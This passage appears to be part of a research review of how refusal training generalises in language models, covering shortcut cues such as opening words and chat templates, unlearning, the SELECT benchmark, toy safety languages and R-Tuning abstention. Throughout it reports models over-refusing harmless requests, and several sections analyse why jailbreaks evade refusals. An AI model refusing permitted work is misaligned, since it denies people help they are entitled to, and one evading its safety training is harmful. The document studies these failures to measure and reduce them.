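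Generic examples don't always have this effect. With the same generic data, an altered Qwen2.5 refused 30.4% of the maths problems and Llama 2 refused 51.18%, while reinforcement learning produced no maths refusals. When Lu and colleagues mixed Alpaca examples with their refusals, the probability of refusing an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached only about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on 256 refused requests and 1,024 Alpaca examples. It got about 56% of GSM8K right, so it refused at most about 44%. But their maths test put eight worked solutions before each problem, which may have encouraged the model to answer.

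### Refusals that follow the first word

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found a much simpler cue in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They studied LLaVA-1.5 models safety-trained on VLGuard, a dataset that pairs unsafe questions about images with refusals and safe ones with answers.

The opening words differed sharply between the safe and unsafe questions. One common question word opened more than 80% of the safe questions, while "Share" opened only unsafe ones. "Share" has nothing to do with harm, but every question in the dataset that began with it was paired with a refusal.

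To test whether the models relied on this cue, Chen and colleagues reworded VLGuard's safe questions to begin with "Share". For example, a question about which drink an image shows became a request to share the type of drink. For the 7-billion-parameter model with safety examples mixed into its training, refusals of safe questions rose from 4.48% to 91.76%. The same model without safety training refused 0.36% of the questions both before and after the change, which shows that the new wording did not in itself make the questions unsafe or hard to answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model, refusals similarly rose from 4.84% to 92.63%.

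Two further checks suggest that the opening word triggers the refusals. When the researchers blanked out "Share" in the input, the probability of a refusal fell. When they blurred the images, added noise or altered the colours, the refusal rate for the reworded questions stayed at about 91%, so the effect didn't depend on fine visual detail.

The cue also worked in the other direction. Changing the opening of harmful questions lowered the 7-billion model's refusals from 99.77% to 70.14%. Most harmless questions in their original wording open with the same word as these changed questions, and the model refused few of them. If it had relied on the opening word alone, it would have refused hardly any of the changed harmful questions either. Some of its refusals must therefore have depended on the rest of the question or on the image, though the model could have been responding to harmfulness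 or to another cue. When a harmless question began with "Share", however, the opening word nearly always outweighed the rest of the question and the image.

The best evidence that the dataset created the cue comes from a second dataset, SPA-VL, which contains pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The question word that VLGuard links with answers is common throughout SPA-VL. When Chen and colleagues tested a model trained on SPA-VL with reinforcement learning, putting that word at the start of harmless questions raised the refusal rate from about 39% to nearly 79%. In the VLGuard models, the word was associated with answering. The models also differ in training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset, but it is hard to see how the word's meaning could cause opposite effects.

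### Unlearning as an alternative

Chen and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by not training refusals at all. They used two methods of *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model while leaving the rest intact. One of them, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's hidden states on harmful material. For a harmful input x, it lowers

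‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is a random vector and c sets its length. Training moves the hidden states for harmful inputs towards a point with no useful meaning, while another part of the loss preserves ordinary behaviour. The other method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes the model's behaviour on harmful inputs diverge from that of the original model.

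Refusals of harmless questions then depended much less on the opening word. Adding "Share" at the start raised the refusal rate from 1.25% to 7.56% in the RMU model and from 2.51% to 11.69% in the NPO model. Accuracy on a standard test of questions about images fell by one to two percentage points. The RMU model gave harmful answers to only 1.29% of unsafe questions in their original form.

But it refused only 4.75% of those questions and gave irrelevant replies to 93.96%. After NPO, roughly half the replies were refusals and half were irrelevant. So a user who asks something harmful often gets an answer to some other question, with no indication that the model has declined.

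This also makes the over-refusal figures difficult to compare. Chen and colleagues counted refusals of harmless questions that began with "Share", which would miss irrelevant replies. Unlearning still needs someone to divide the training inputs into harmful and harmless ones, and the opening words are as unevenly split between the two groups as before. A model could therefore, in principle, learn to reply irrelevantly whenever a question begins with "Share". The accuracy tests make general confusion unlikely, but they used ordinary questions that had not been changed to begin with "Share".

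### Three phases of reinforcement learning

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked two cues as they formed in reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The cues were sensitive vocabulary and the chat template, which is the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. Nearly every safety example contains such a template, so a model can come to depend on it when refusing.

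To measure this dependence, they compared how often a model withstood harmful requests with and without the template. They call the difference the template gap. During reinforcement learning they tracked the gap along with the reward, the over-refusal rate and the size of the loss that drives the updates, and they describe three phases:

- Up to about step 40, the reward climbed quickly, over-refusal rose and the template gap widened. They conclude that the model was learning to refuse in response to the format.
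- From step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed while over-refusal went on rising. They interpret this as a shift from format to vocabulary.
- After step 100, the reward levelled off near its maximum and the loss shrank, so the model had little left to learn from.

The template gap is direct evidence for the first phase. The evidence for the second phase depends more on interpretation, because over-refusal would also rise if the model became more likely to refuse any sensitive request, regardless of its vocabulary.

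In a separate test meant to settle this, the researchers had GPT-4o write a harmless partner for each of 150 harmful requests, using the same sensitive words for a different purpose. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model refused the harmless partners almost as often as the harmful requests (94.67% versus 98.67%). But the test didn't include harmless requests without the sensitive words, so it doesn't show how much the words themselves contributed to the refusals.

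The training data offer a simpler explanation for part of the result. In the reported set-up for the 7-billion-parameter model, 400 harmful requests came with 220 harmless ones, all produced by the new method, so the ordinary runs seem to have had none. Training that rewards only refusals does not teach a model when to answer. The ordinarily trained model still solved 91.8% of a set of difficult maths problems, compared with 92.8% before safety training. Although apparently trained without harmless examples, it kept answering maths questions that Xue and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 would probably have refused. It refused too broadly, but only among requests that sounded sensitive.

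### Why simple cues might win

Liu and colleagues explain the phases by two known tendencies of gradient training. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency to pick up simple features before complex ones. *Gradient starvation* occurs when the simple features reduce the error so far that too little remains to train the complex ones. They illustrate both with a linear model,

Ŷ = θ_C·C + θ_S·S

in which Ŷ is the predicted response, C stands for the features that carry the user's intent and S for the cue. The θs are the weights that training adjusts. Intent takes many forms, so C varies a great deal from one request to the next, while S hardly varies. If e is the error signal for an example, the gradient is e·C for the intent weights and e·S for the cue weights. The cue updates all point in much the same direction and add up, while the intent updates partly cancel.

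Once the cue alone predicts the refusal, the error e is close to zero. e·C is then also close to zero, so the model stops learning about intent. According to Liu and colleagues, this doesn't happen in maths because every problem has a different answer. No constant feature can predict all the answers, so an error remains and the model has to learn more.

They present this analysis as a heuristic, not as a theorem about language models. It describes training on refusals alone more closely than training on the mixtures that developers usually use. If S is nearly the same in every example, then θ_S·S is a constant, and the linear model has learned to refuse always. To learn a cue that separates refused requests from others, it would need answered examples in which S is absent.

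The third phase has a more exact explanation. Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each request and training compares their rewards. Each response gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where R is the reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that three out of four responses earn a reward of 1 and the fourth earns 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the successful responses have an advantage of about 0.58 and the failure has one of about −1.73. If all four earn 1, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer changes the model. This happens whether the model refuses because of harm or because of a cue. A vanishing gradient therefore explains why a cue would persist once a model has learned it, but not why the model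 learned it in the first place.

### Finding cues by masking words

To find the vocabulary cues, Liu and colleagues start with a harmful request that the model refuses. They replace one token with a neutral mask and calculate how far the probability of that same refusal changes. For token i the score is

|mean over t of [log π(yₜ | request with i masked) − log π(yₜ | full request)]|

where the yₜ are the tokens of the refusal, each predicted from the ones before it. They keep the model's written reasoning fixed, so the score concerns the final response. They also average it over three versions of the template, because a token can matter more in one format than in another.

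In a request about insider trading, the highest-scoring tokens included "unpublished", "knowledge", "prices" and a fragment of "sophisticated". GPT-4o then wrote a harmless request with the same tokens, about presenting unpublished research on market dynamics at a conference. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a helpful answer to it, and the pair went into the training data.

A high score shows that a token influences the refusal, but it doesn't show that the token is only a superficial cue. If masking "steal" makes a refusal less likely, the model may be responding to the harm itself. Because the score uses the absolute value, it also doesn't distinguish tokens that encourage a refusal from tokens that discourage one.

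A comparison in the same paper suggests that the choice of tokens may not matter much for the remedy. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to answer 48.67% of harmless requests properly. Adding harmless examples built around the highest-scoring tokens reduced this to 28%, while examples built around random tokens from the same harmful requests reduced it to 35.33%, about two-thirds of the improvement. The choice of tokens mattered more for safety, since the model withstood 85.86% of harmful requests with the highest-scoring tokens and 80.22% with the random ones.

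Liu and colleagues use a different remedy for the format cue. They block the model's attention to the template during part of training and teach the model to give the same safe response without it. The results below are for reinforcement learning with and without the two remedies. An answer with needless warnings counts as a failure to answer a harmless request.

| | Harmless requests not properly answered: original / ordinary / new | Harmful requests withstood: ordinary / new | Template gap, in points: ordinary / new |
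|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.67% / 74.33% / 31.00% | 99.91% / 97.07% | 6.54 / 3.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3.00% / 42.33% / 20.33% | 99.53% / 95.01% | 11.65 / 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.33% / 34.00% / 18.67% | 99.55% / 98.29% | 13.46 / 5.38 |

Over-refusal fell by 45% to 58% in relative terms, while safety scores fell by up to 4.5 points. The average score on maths, coding and general knowledge rose slightly for all three models. On the 150 pairs, refusals of the harmless partners fell from 94.67% to 32.67%, while refusals of the harmful requests barely changed. This is the clearest sign that the models became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but the harmless partners came from the same procedure as the training examples, so the test used prompts similar to those in training.

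The two remedies also had largely separate effects. Without the harmless examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's over-refusal went back up to 70%, but its template gap stayed small at 2.64 points. Without the attention blocking, over-refusal was 28.67% and the gap grew to 12.94 points, twice as large as after ordinary training. Format and vocabulary therefore seem to be distinct cues, and suppressing one can increase a model's dependence on the other. The researchers acknowledge that models may also rely on other cues, such as the position of words or the style of responses.

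### How much depends on the data

In all three studies, the refused examples shared a cue that was rare or absent in the answered ones. Alpaca contains few requests that resemble the harmful ones in Xue and colleagues' data. VLGuard has no safe questions that begin with "Share", and Liu and colleagues' ordinary runs seem to have had no harmless examples. When Xue's and Liu's teams added harmless requests that shared the cue, their models relied on it less.

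These results show that models learn cues from particular datasets, but not that refusal training must produce such cues. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, though they don't study refusals. They argue that the way a dataset was collected can tie an incidental property to the task, and that fine-tuning then teaches both. Their derivation assumes, among other conditions, that the property is consistent across examples and that its link with the task would be unexpected under the original model. They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training on insecure code made a model misbehave on unrelated topics. The effect did not appear when the researchers presented the same code as educational.

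The position of the refusal within the response also matters. Kim and Kim kept the refused requests the same and only moved the stock refusal sentence from the beginning of the response to the end. Llama 3.1 then answered 60% of XSTest's harmless questions instead of 39%. Stock wording can also mislead classifiers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a training set for safety classifiers in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", and links this to classifiers' reliance on refusal wording.

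The models in these studies are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the text models were trained on at most about a thousand harmful requests. Developers such as NVIDIA and Reflection AI already penalise needless refusals during training, which should weaken the cues that their harmless examples cover. The experiments don't estimate how many other cues remain.

The remedies also differ in which mistakes they can correct. Xue and colleagues keep the harmless content of a request and remove the harmful words, while Liu and colleagues keep the sensitive words and change the purpose. A model trained only on Xue's examples could still rely on harmful words, and one trained only on Liu's could rely on signs of a respectable setting, such as an academic conference. Neither group added harmful requests in bland language, which would test whether a model recognizes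 harm when the wording doesn't signal it.

It is also unclear exactly which requests the models should have refused. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify which of their rewritten requests were harmless, and Liu and colleagues used it to write the harmless partners in their tests. A human expert who checked a sample of the partners judged 98.67% of them benign, so gross errors are rare. But there is no exact definition of harm to check these judgements against, and when a trained model refuses a borderline request, it may have followed a cue or learned a slightly different boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

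## Experiments in which the concept to be refused is defined exactly

Harm is a difficult concept to use for testing how refusals generalise, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Most released chat models have also had safety training, which can affect how they respond to new training. Two studies avoid these problems, one by using harmless topics and the other by inventing a small language with its own definition of "unsafe".

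### Teaching a model to refuse questions about rivers

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, built a benchmark called SELECT from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The graph records, for example, that the Nile is a river and that rivers and oceans are both bodies of water. If a developer wants a model to refuse all questions about rivers, the graph determines that the model should refuse questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

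SELECT has three measures:

- The *abstention rate* is the share of questions about the concept itself that the model refuses.
- *Generalisation* is the share of questions about its sub-concepts, such as the Nile, that the model refuses.
- *Specificity* is the share of questions about neighbouring concepts that the model answers. The neighbours of rivers are the broader concepts above them and the other concepts with the same parent, such as oceans.

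Low generalisation means missed refusals, and low specificity means over-refusal. A model that refuses everything has perfect generalisation and no specificity.

The benchmark covers 394 single concepts, with questions written by GPT-4o. Vasisht and colleagues made models refuse one concept at a time and compared five techniques. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt names the concept and tells the model to refuse questions about it. Few-shot prompting adds six examples with written reasoning. Steering uses one direction to detect whether a question is about the concept and, if so, adds a refusal direction to the hidden states. Supervised fine-tuning uses 320 refusals and 1,600 ordinary answers, and the fifth technique follows it with DPO. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

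| Technique | Abstention rate | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 97.4% | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 97.0% | 83.8% | 68.6% |
| Steering | 97.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.2% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 70.2% | 67.4% | 75.5% |

The two techniques with the best generalisation have the worst specificity, so the techniques seem to differ more in how widely they cause refusals than in how closely those refusals match the concept.

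Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was 21 to 26 percentage points lower for sub-concepts than for the concept itself with prompting and steering, but only 7 points lower with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also caused more over-refusal than steering. On the four models tested with both methods, specificity averaged about 69% with fine-tuning and 86% with steering.

The 7-point figure makes fine-tuning look better at generalising than it is, because half of the questions that the fine-tuned models learned to refuse were about sub-concepts, which are part of what the generalisation measure tests. The other techniques used far fewer questions about sub-concepts. There were two in the few-shot prompts and five among the twenty questions that steering used to find a concept.

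In Llama 3.1, refusals also spread further around narrow concepts, with specificity falling from the broad concepts at the top of the graph to the specific ones lower down. One would expect this if refusals spread by similarity, since two kinds of river probably have more in common than a place and a product.

### Do the models know what belongs to the concept?

A model might answer questions about the Nile because it doesn't know that the Nile is a river. To test this, Vasisht and colleagues asked the models whether each sub-concept was an instance, subtype or category of its parent. They estimate that missing knowledge explains at most about 35% of the failures to generalise. In the remaining cases, the model classified the sub-concept correctly but still answered questions about it. This resembles the disconnection hypothesis, except that it concerns a question's topic rather than its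 harmfulness.

The true share could be higher, though. The correct answer to these test questions was always "True", so a model that agreed with everything would have scored perfectly, whether or not it had learned the relations. And a model that can confirm a relation when asked may not recall it when given an ordinary travel question about Egypt.

The failures also depended on the technique. Prompting and fine-tuning did well on different concepts, and most correlations between techniques were below 0.5. But two models given the same few-shot prompts tended to struggle with the same concepts (the correlation between Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B was 0.81). This suggests that generalisation doesn't depend only on how a model organises its concepts, because different techniques should then fail on much the same concepts.

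### Refusing a combination but not its parts

Harm often depends on a combination of things that are harmless separately, so SELECT also includes 156 combined concepts, such as "water bodies in England". A model that refuses questions about this concept should also refuse questions about rivers in London, but not questions about water bodies in Africa or about England in general.

Supervised fine-tuning did badly on combinations of concepts. The models refused about 90% of questions about a combination's sub-concepts, but they answered only 47.7% of the neighbouring questions they should have answered, compared with about 69% for single concepts. With steering, the share of neighbouring questions answered fell by about as much, from about 86% for single concepts to 64% for combinations.

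A model that refused everything about England and everything about bodies of water would produce this kind of result, but so would a model that had become more inclined to refuse in general. The specificity score can't show whether the models learned the parts instead of the conjunction, because it doesn't separate neighbours that share one part from neighbours that share the other.

A model could represent a conjunction simply, by adding 1 to a refusal score for each part that is present. A question about water bodies in England would score 2, a question with only one of these parts would score 1, and an unrelated question would score 0. If all the training examples score 2 or 0, the natural threshold is 1, and questions with one part fall on it. Adding answered examples with one part would raise the threshold to about 1.5, and the same score would then give the right result. On this account,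 the model over-refuses because its training data has too few such examples.

A better test would include all four cases. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) does this for models that read images, using 167 pairs of an image and a request that are harmless separately but harmful together. Each pair appears in four versions, with both parts, only the image, only the request, or neither. If R measures the model's tendency to refuse, the effect of the combination itself is

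R(both) − R(image only) − R(request only) + R(neither)

In the example above, this is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the score only adds up the parts. A positive value would mean that the combination increases refusals by more than the sum of its parts' separate effects.

Training on matched examples can at least produce the right behaviour. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a robot-control model on five families of tasks, each with two safe instructions and a similar unsafe one. After training on safe tasks alone, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. When the training also included refusals, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the unsafe ones. With so few families, the model could have learned particular instructions instead of a general rule. A robot can also fail to complete an unsafe task without refusing it.

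Refusals of harmless topics were also fragile. Vasisht and colleagues altered questions on 30 SELECT concepts using ten known types of jailbreak and reported the worst result for each technique. Llama 3.1's abstention rate after supervised fine-tuning fell from about 80% to 0.3%, although the questions were still about the forbidden topic. The weakness is therefore not limited to harmful topics, so experiments on harmless ones can help explain it.

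### An artificial language with safe and unsafe requests

In the experiment in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), each request combines a task with an object, and whether it is safe depends on both. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe.

In the artificial language, an object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a grammar. A task is a symbol that stands for a rule, such as replacing every A with a D and every B with a C. Each input contains two tasks and one object, and the correct response is the string produced by applying both rules to the object.

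The objects belonged to two families, one mostly safe and the other mostly unsafe. Safety training used ten tasks. Two were unsafe with either family, two were safe with either family, and six were unsafe only with the second family. For unsafe inputs, the model had to produce only a "null" symbol, which represented a refusal.

The researchers first trained small models, with about three million parameters, to use the language, then taught them to refuse by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a form of unlearning. In an ordinary test, on new inputs of the kinds used in training, the models seemed to have learned the concept. Every version was at least 98.6% accurate on safe inputs and produced the null symbol at least 99.6% of the time on unsafe ones.

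To test this, Jain and colleagues held two task symbols out of safety training. The models had already learned to use both, and each stood for exactly the same rule as one of the other ten symbols. An input that was unsafe with a familiar symbol was therefore just as unsafe with its held-out equivalent. But a model trained with DPO carried out unsafe inputs containing held-out symbols with 96.1% accuracy, compared with 11.8% for ordinary unsafe inputs. Its refusals depended on the familiar symbols rather than their meaning, as the cue hypothesis predicts.

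The same model produced the null symbol for 99.6% of its output on ordinary unsafe inputs, so the 11.8% accuracy must have been scored differently, and these accuracies are not simply rates of missed refusal. Even so, the rise from 11.8% to 96.1% is too large to dismiss because of the difference in scoring.

Jain and colleagues also tested inputs that mixed safe and unsafe elements. The DPO model's accuracy was 31.5% when one task was safe and the other unsafe, and 97.2% when the object combined material from both families. It is less clear that the responses scored as wrong here were mistakes, because the artificial language's definition of "unsafe" covers only unmixed inputs and leaves mixed ones undecided.

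### How the training changes the weights

Part of each layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers, a, by a matrix of weights, W. Safety training changes the matrix by some amount ΔW, so the output becomes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

Jain and colleagues found that, in the last layers of their models, the added term ΔWa was near zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix W could not produce (the null space of W transposed).

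For example, suppose W turns the pair (a₁, a₂) into (a₁, a₂, 0), leaving the third number unused, and unsafe inputs have a high a₂. Training then adds 4a₂ to the third number. A safe input (1, 0) still gives (1, 0, 0), but an unsafe input (0.6, 0.8) now gives (0.6, 0.8, 3.2). Later parts of the model can then refuse when the third number is high and treat safe inputs as before. If someone alters the unsafe input so that its internal representation becomes (0.99, 0.1), the third number drops to 0.4, which may be too low to cause a refusal.

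To test whether ΔW caused the refusals, the researchers multiplied it by factors from 0 to 1.5. As the factor increased, the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart. After supervised fine-tuning, a factor above 1 also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss of performance on safe inputs. Scaling ΔW didn't give the same benefit after DPO or unlearning.

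The null-space result is less striking than it sounds, because W turns 192 numbers into 768 in these models and so leaves at least 576 output dimensions unused. Even a random direction would have about three-quarters of its squared length in those dimensions. The finding therefore depends on a comparison with models trained further without refusals. Their weight changes lay less in the unused dimensions, which suggests that refusal training had an effect beyond what the layer's shape would produce.

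### Safe and unsafe clusters

The extra term separates the two kinds of input into clusters. Jain and colleagues measured this by comparing an input's distance from the average unsafe input with its distance from the average safe one:

τ = |a − μ_unsafe| − |a − μ_safe|

Here a is the layer's output for the input, and each μ is the average output over many inputs of one kind. A positive value means the input lies closer to the safe average. The clusters were clearest in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised fine-tuning did. The unsafe cluster also became narrow, with about 62% of its variation along a single direction, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

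Successful jailbreaks lay much closer to the safe cluster than ordinary unsafe inputs did, and stronger attacks lay closer than weaker ones. ΔW had little effect on these jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work because the model processes them as if they were safe, so they never trigger the change that causes refusals.

This evidence is partly circular, like Xue and colleagues' measurements of refused requests. The researchers analysed only successful jailbreaks and measured them around the point where the model begins its response, when any two inputs it is about to answer may look alike. The clusters could represent the decision to refuse as easily as the property that should determine it, so they don't distinguish the cue hypothesis from the disconnection hypothesis. The held-out symbols are better evidence because their meaning was known in advance.

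### Evidence from ordinary language models

Jain and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The chat versions separated safe from unsafe prompts in their deeper layers, but the pretrained-only versions did not. For Llama 2, the weight changes also lay largely in the null space of the original weights.

These checks have two main limits. First, Meta had not released a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, so the researchers compared the chat model with the pretrained one. The differences between those two models reflect instruction training as well as safety training. Second, each prompt combined a verb and an object. The unsafe prompts used verbs such as "hijack" and "poison", while the safe ones used verbs such as "teach" and "compose", so a cluster of alarming verbs would look the same as a cluster of harmful requests.

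*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained toy models to refuse one of two exactly defined copying tasks and found that the last two layers were mostly responsible for the refusals. This is consistent with the strong separation that Jain and colleagues saw in deep layers.

The evidence on jailbreaks is more mixed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that effective jailbreaks lowered an internal harmfulness signal in most of the four chat models it studied, but larger drops didn't clearly go with more effective jailbreaks. Of the three kinds of jailbreak compared in *HARC*, only one clustered closely with harmless prompts, and another left the harmfulness signal intact. *TERM* (2026) plotted jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B in two dimensions and found them spread across several regions, where they overlapped with harmless inputs.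 Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, so this is only rough evidence, but it doesn't suggest that all jailbreaks end up in one place.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts looked broadly similar inside several models but differed consistently in particular layers. Using those differences to bypass some layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got proper answers. The method may be detecting the jailbreaks' unusual form rather than their harmfulness.

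### A challenge to the idea of a separate safety mechanism

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then trained the models further on maths problems or harmful examples. Changes along these directions had unusually strong effects in both cases, improving maths and increasing harmful behaviour. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful training.

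The researchers also trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. Removing the part of the change along the safety directions reduced both harmful behaviour and maths performance. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

This is evidence against the idea that a few weight directions contain only safety. ΔW could still respond mainly to unsafe requests, because a set of weights could have little effect on safe prompts after safety training even if changing those weights in further training has large effects on maths.

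Ponkshe and colleagues also found that, inside the models, harmful prompts from two different datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths prompts. Their measure compares the directions along which each group varies strongly, but not where the groups lie along those directions. If all the harmful prompts were near +5 on an axis and all the maths prompts near −5, they would overlap completely on this measure, even though their signs would separate them. The result is therefore compatible with the clusters that Jain and colleagues found.

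### Gains in precision and losses in realism

An exact definition lets researchers count errors without asking a judge whether each request is harmful. It also allows tests that would be hard to run in English. For example, Jain and colleagues knew that a held-out symbol meant exactly the same as a familiar one, whereas two English phrases usually differ slightly in tone or implication.

SELECT is less exact than its graph suggests, because the graph classifies concepts, not questions. A question about ocean pollution might also concern rivers. The researchers checked 180 of GPT-4o's questions and found them relevant to their concepts, but a question relevant to one concept may also be relevant to its neighbour. Their refusal detector also misclassified 8.8% of the answers in a labelled sample as refusals, so the models may over-refuse somewhat less than the specificity figures suggest. Some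 of the combinations, such as dumping plastics in rivers or drinking alcohol at universities, are not entirely neutral.

A more basic difference from harm refusals is that there is no obvious reason to refuse questions about rivers. A model has to work out the boundary from a few dozen examples, most of which would also fit a ban on geography. Pretraining may already have given the model a suitable concept of harm, which refusals might follow more closely than they follow an arbitrary topic. But harmful requests have less in common with one another than questions about rivers do. SELECT's error rates therefore can't be treated as an upper or lower bound for harm refusals.

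The artificial language has a simpler definition of safety than any real policy. Its rule could be written as a score that gives 2 points to a task that is always unsafe, 1 to a task whose safety depends on the object and 0 to a task that is always safe, then adds 1 if the object is from the unsafe family. An unmixed input is unsafe if it scores at least 2. Real judgements of harm can also depend on the user's intentions, who might get hurt and how much the answer would help, which can't be reduced to a short list of scores.

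Newer artificial worlds are somewhat closer to ordinary language. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) introduces MedSafetyWorld, a set of relations between chemical compounds and their effects, written in English. Models learn to answer questions about these effects and refuse requests to cause the harmful ones. They have the architecture of a 135-million-parameter language model, about 45 times the size of Jain and colleagues' models, and are trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of text. The researchers still know everything the models have seen. They also know exactly which outcomes count as harmful, but only because they listed those outcomes themselves.

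## What models learn when they are trained to say they do not know

Vasisht and colleagues could list in advance which topics a model should refuse. Nobody can make such a list of what a model doesn't know, because each model has its own gaps and further training changes them. Developers therefore quiz the model first and use the questions it gets wrong as the examples to refuse. Many of these questions concern obscure people or use unusual wording, so a model could learn to abstain whenever a question looks unfamiliar and still do well on most tests.

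### R-Tuning and the "meta-skill" claim

R-Tuning, a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues, became a standard baseline for later work. The original model answers every training question once. The researchers check its answers against the reference answers and put the questions it got right in a "certain" set and those it got wrong in an "uncertain" set. To each example they add a question asking whether the model is sure and the matching reply, "I am sure" or "I am unsure". They then fine-tune the model on both sets, counting the loss only on the answer and the statement of confidence.

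In this version, even the uncertain examples contain the correct answer, so the model learns to give the answer while expressing doubt about it. A variant replaces the answer with the expression of doubt, and most later methods replace it with "I don't know".

Another variant needs no reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers compute

u = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer j. If all ten agree, u is 0; if they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest u become the uncertain set. This variant scored higher than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons, although it treats a mistake that the model makes ten times out of ten as knowledge.

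Zhang and colleagues describe the ability learned through R-Tuning as a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. To test this, they trained models on half of the subject areas in a dataset and tested them on the other half. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when correct answers rank above wrong ones. On the unseen subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons, with differences ranging from −3.5 to +13.2 points. Training on five datasets together also improved the score on a sixth. But average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so these gains may not come entirely from better awareness of what it knows.

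R-Tuned models refused between 87% and 99% of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused between 1% and 35%. But these test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that always expressed doubt would have scored 100%. The higher refusal rate therefore doesn't show what the refusals depend on.

A model could have learned to say "unsure" in response to unusual text, without judging whether it knew the answer. This is a simpler explanation than a meta-skill, and one of the paper's own measurements fits it. Zhang and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each training question, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. The uncertain questions had higher perplexity in 13 of 15 comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the averages were 115.87 for uncertain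 questions and 22.20 for certain ones. The researchers take this as support for their way of sorting the questions.

### A blind guess for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a general account of this. When a fine-tuning example concerns something the model knows, the model can lower its loss by linking the question to the answer. When it concerns something unfamiliar, the model has no such link to draw on, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with unfamiliar questions. The best response of this sort is the distribution P that minimises

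Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

where L is the loss and sᵢ is the target response or reward for example i. P is the same for every unfamiliar question, so it amounts to a blind guess. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar enough.

They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B by changing only the responses for unfamiliar training examples. In one experiment with MMLU, the correct options in the training data were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the familiar examples stayed the same, but half the unfamiliar ones had B as the target and half had C. Both models favoured the correct option on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

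Models learned to say "I don't know" the way they learned any other response. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a model trained with "I don't know" as the reply to unfamiliar examples gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but they weren't linked to unfamiliarity, and its tendency to abstain didn't vary with familiarity. Since the number of refusals was the same, the difference came from which questions they were paired with.

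Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Kang and colleagues awarded 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a model that is right with probability p can expect 5p − 3 points from answering. If the penalty for abstaining is also 3 points, answering is never worse, but if there is no penalty, abstaining is better whenever p is below 0.6. The model penalised for abstaining guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, while the model with no such penalty abstained more often as questions became less familiar.

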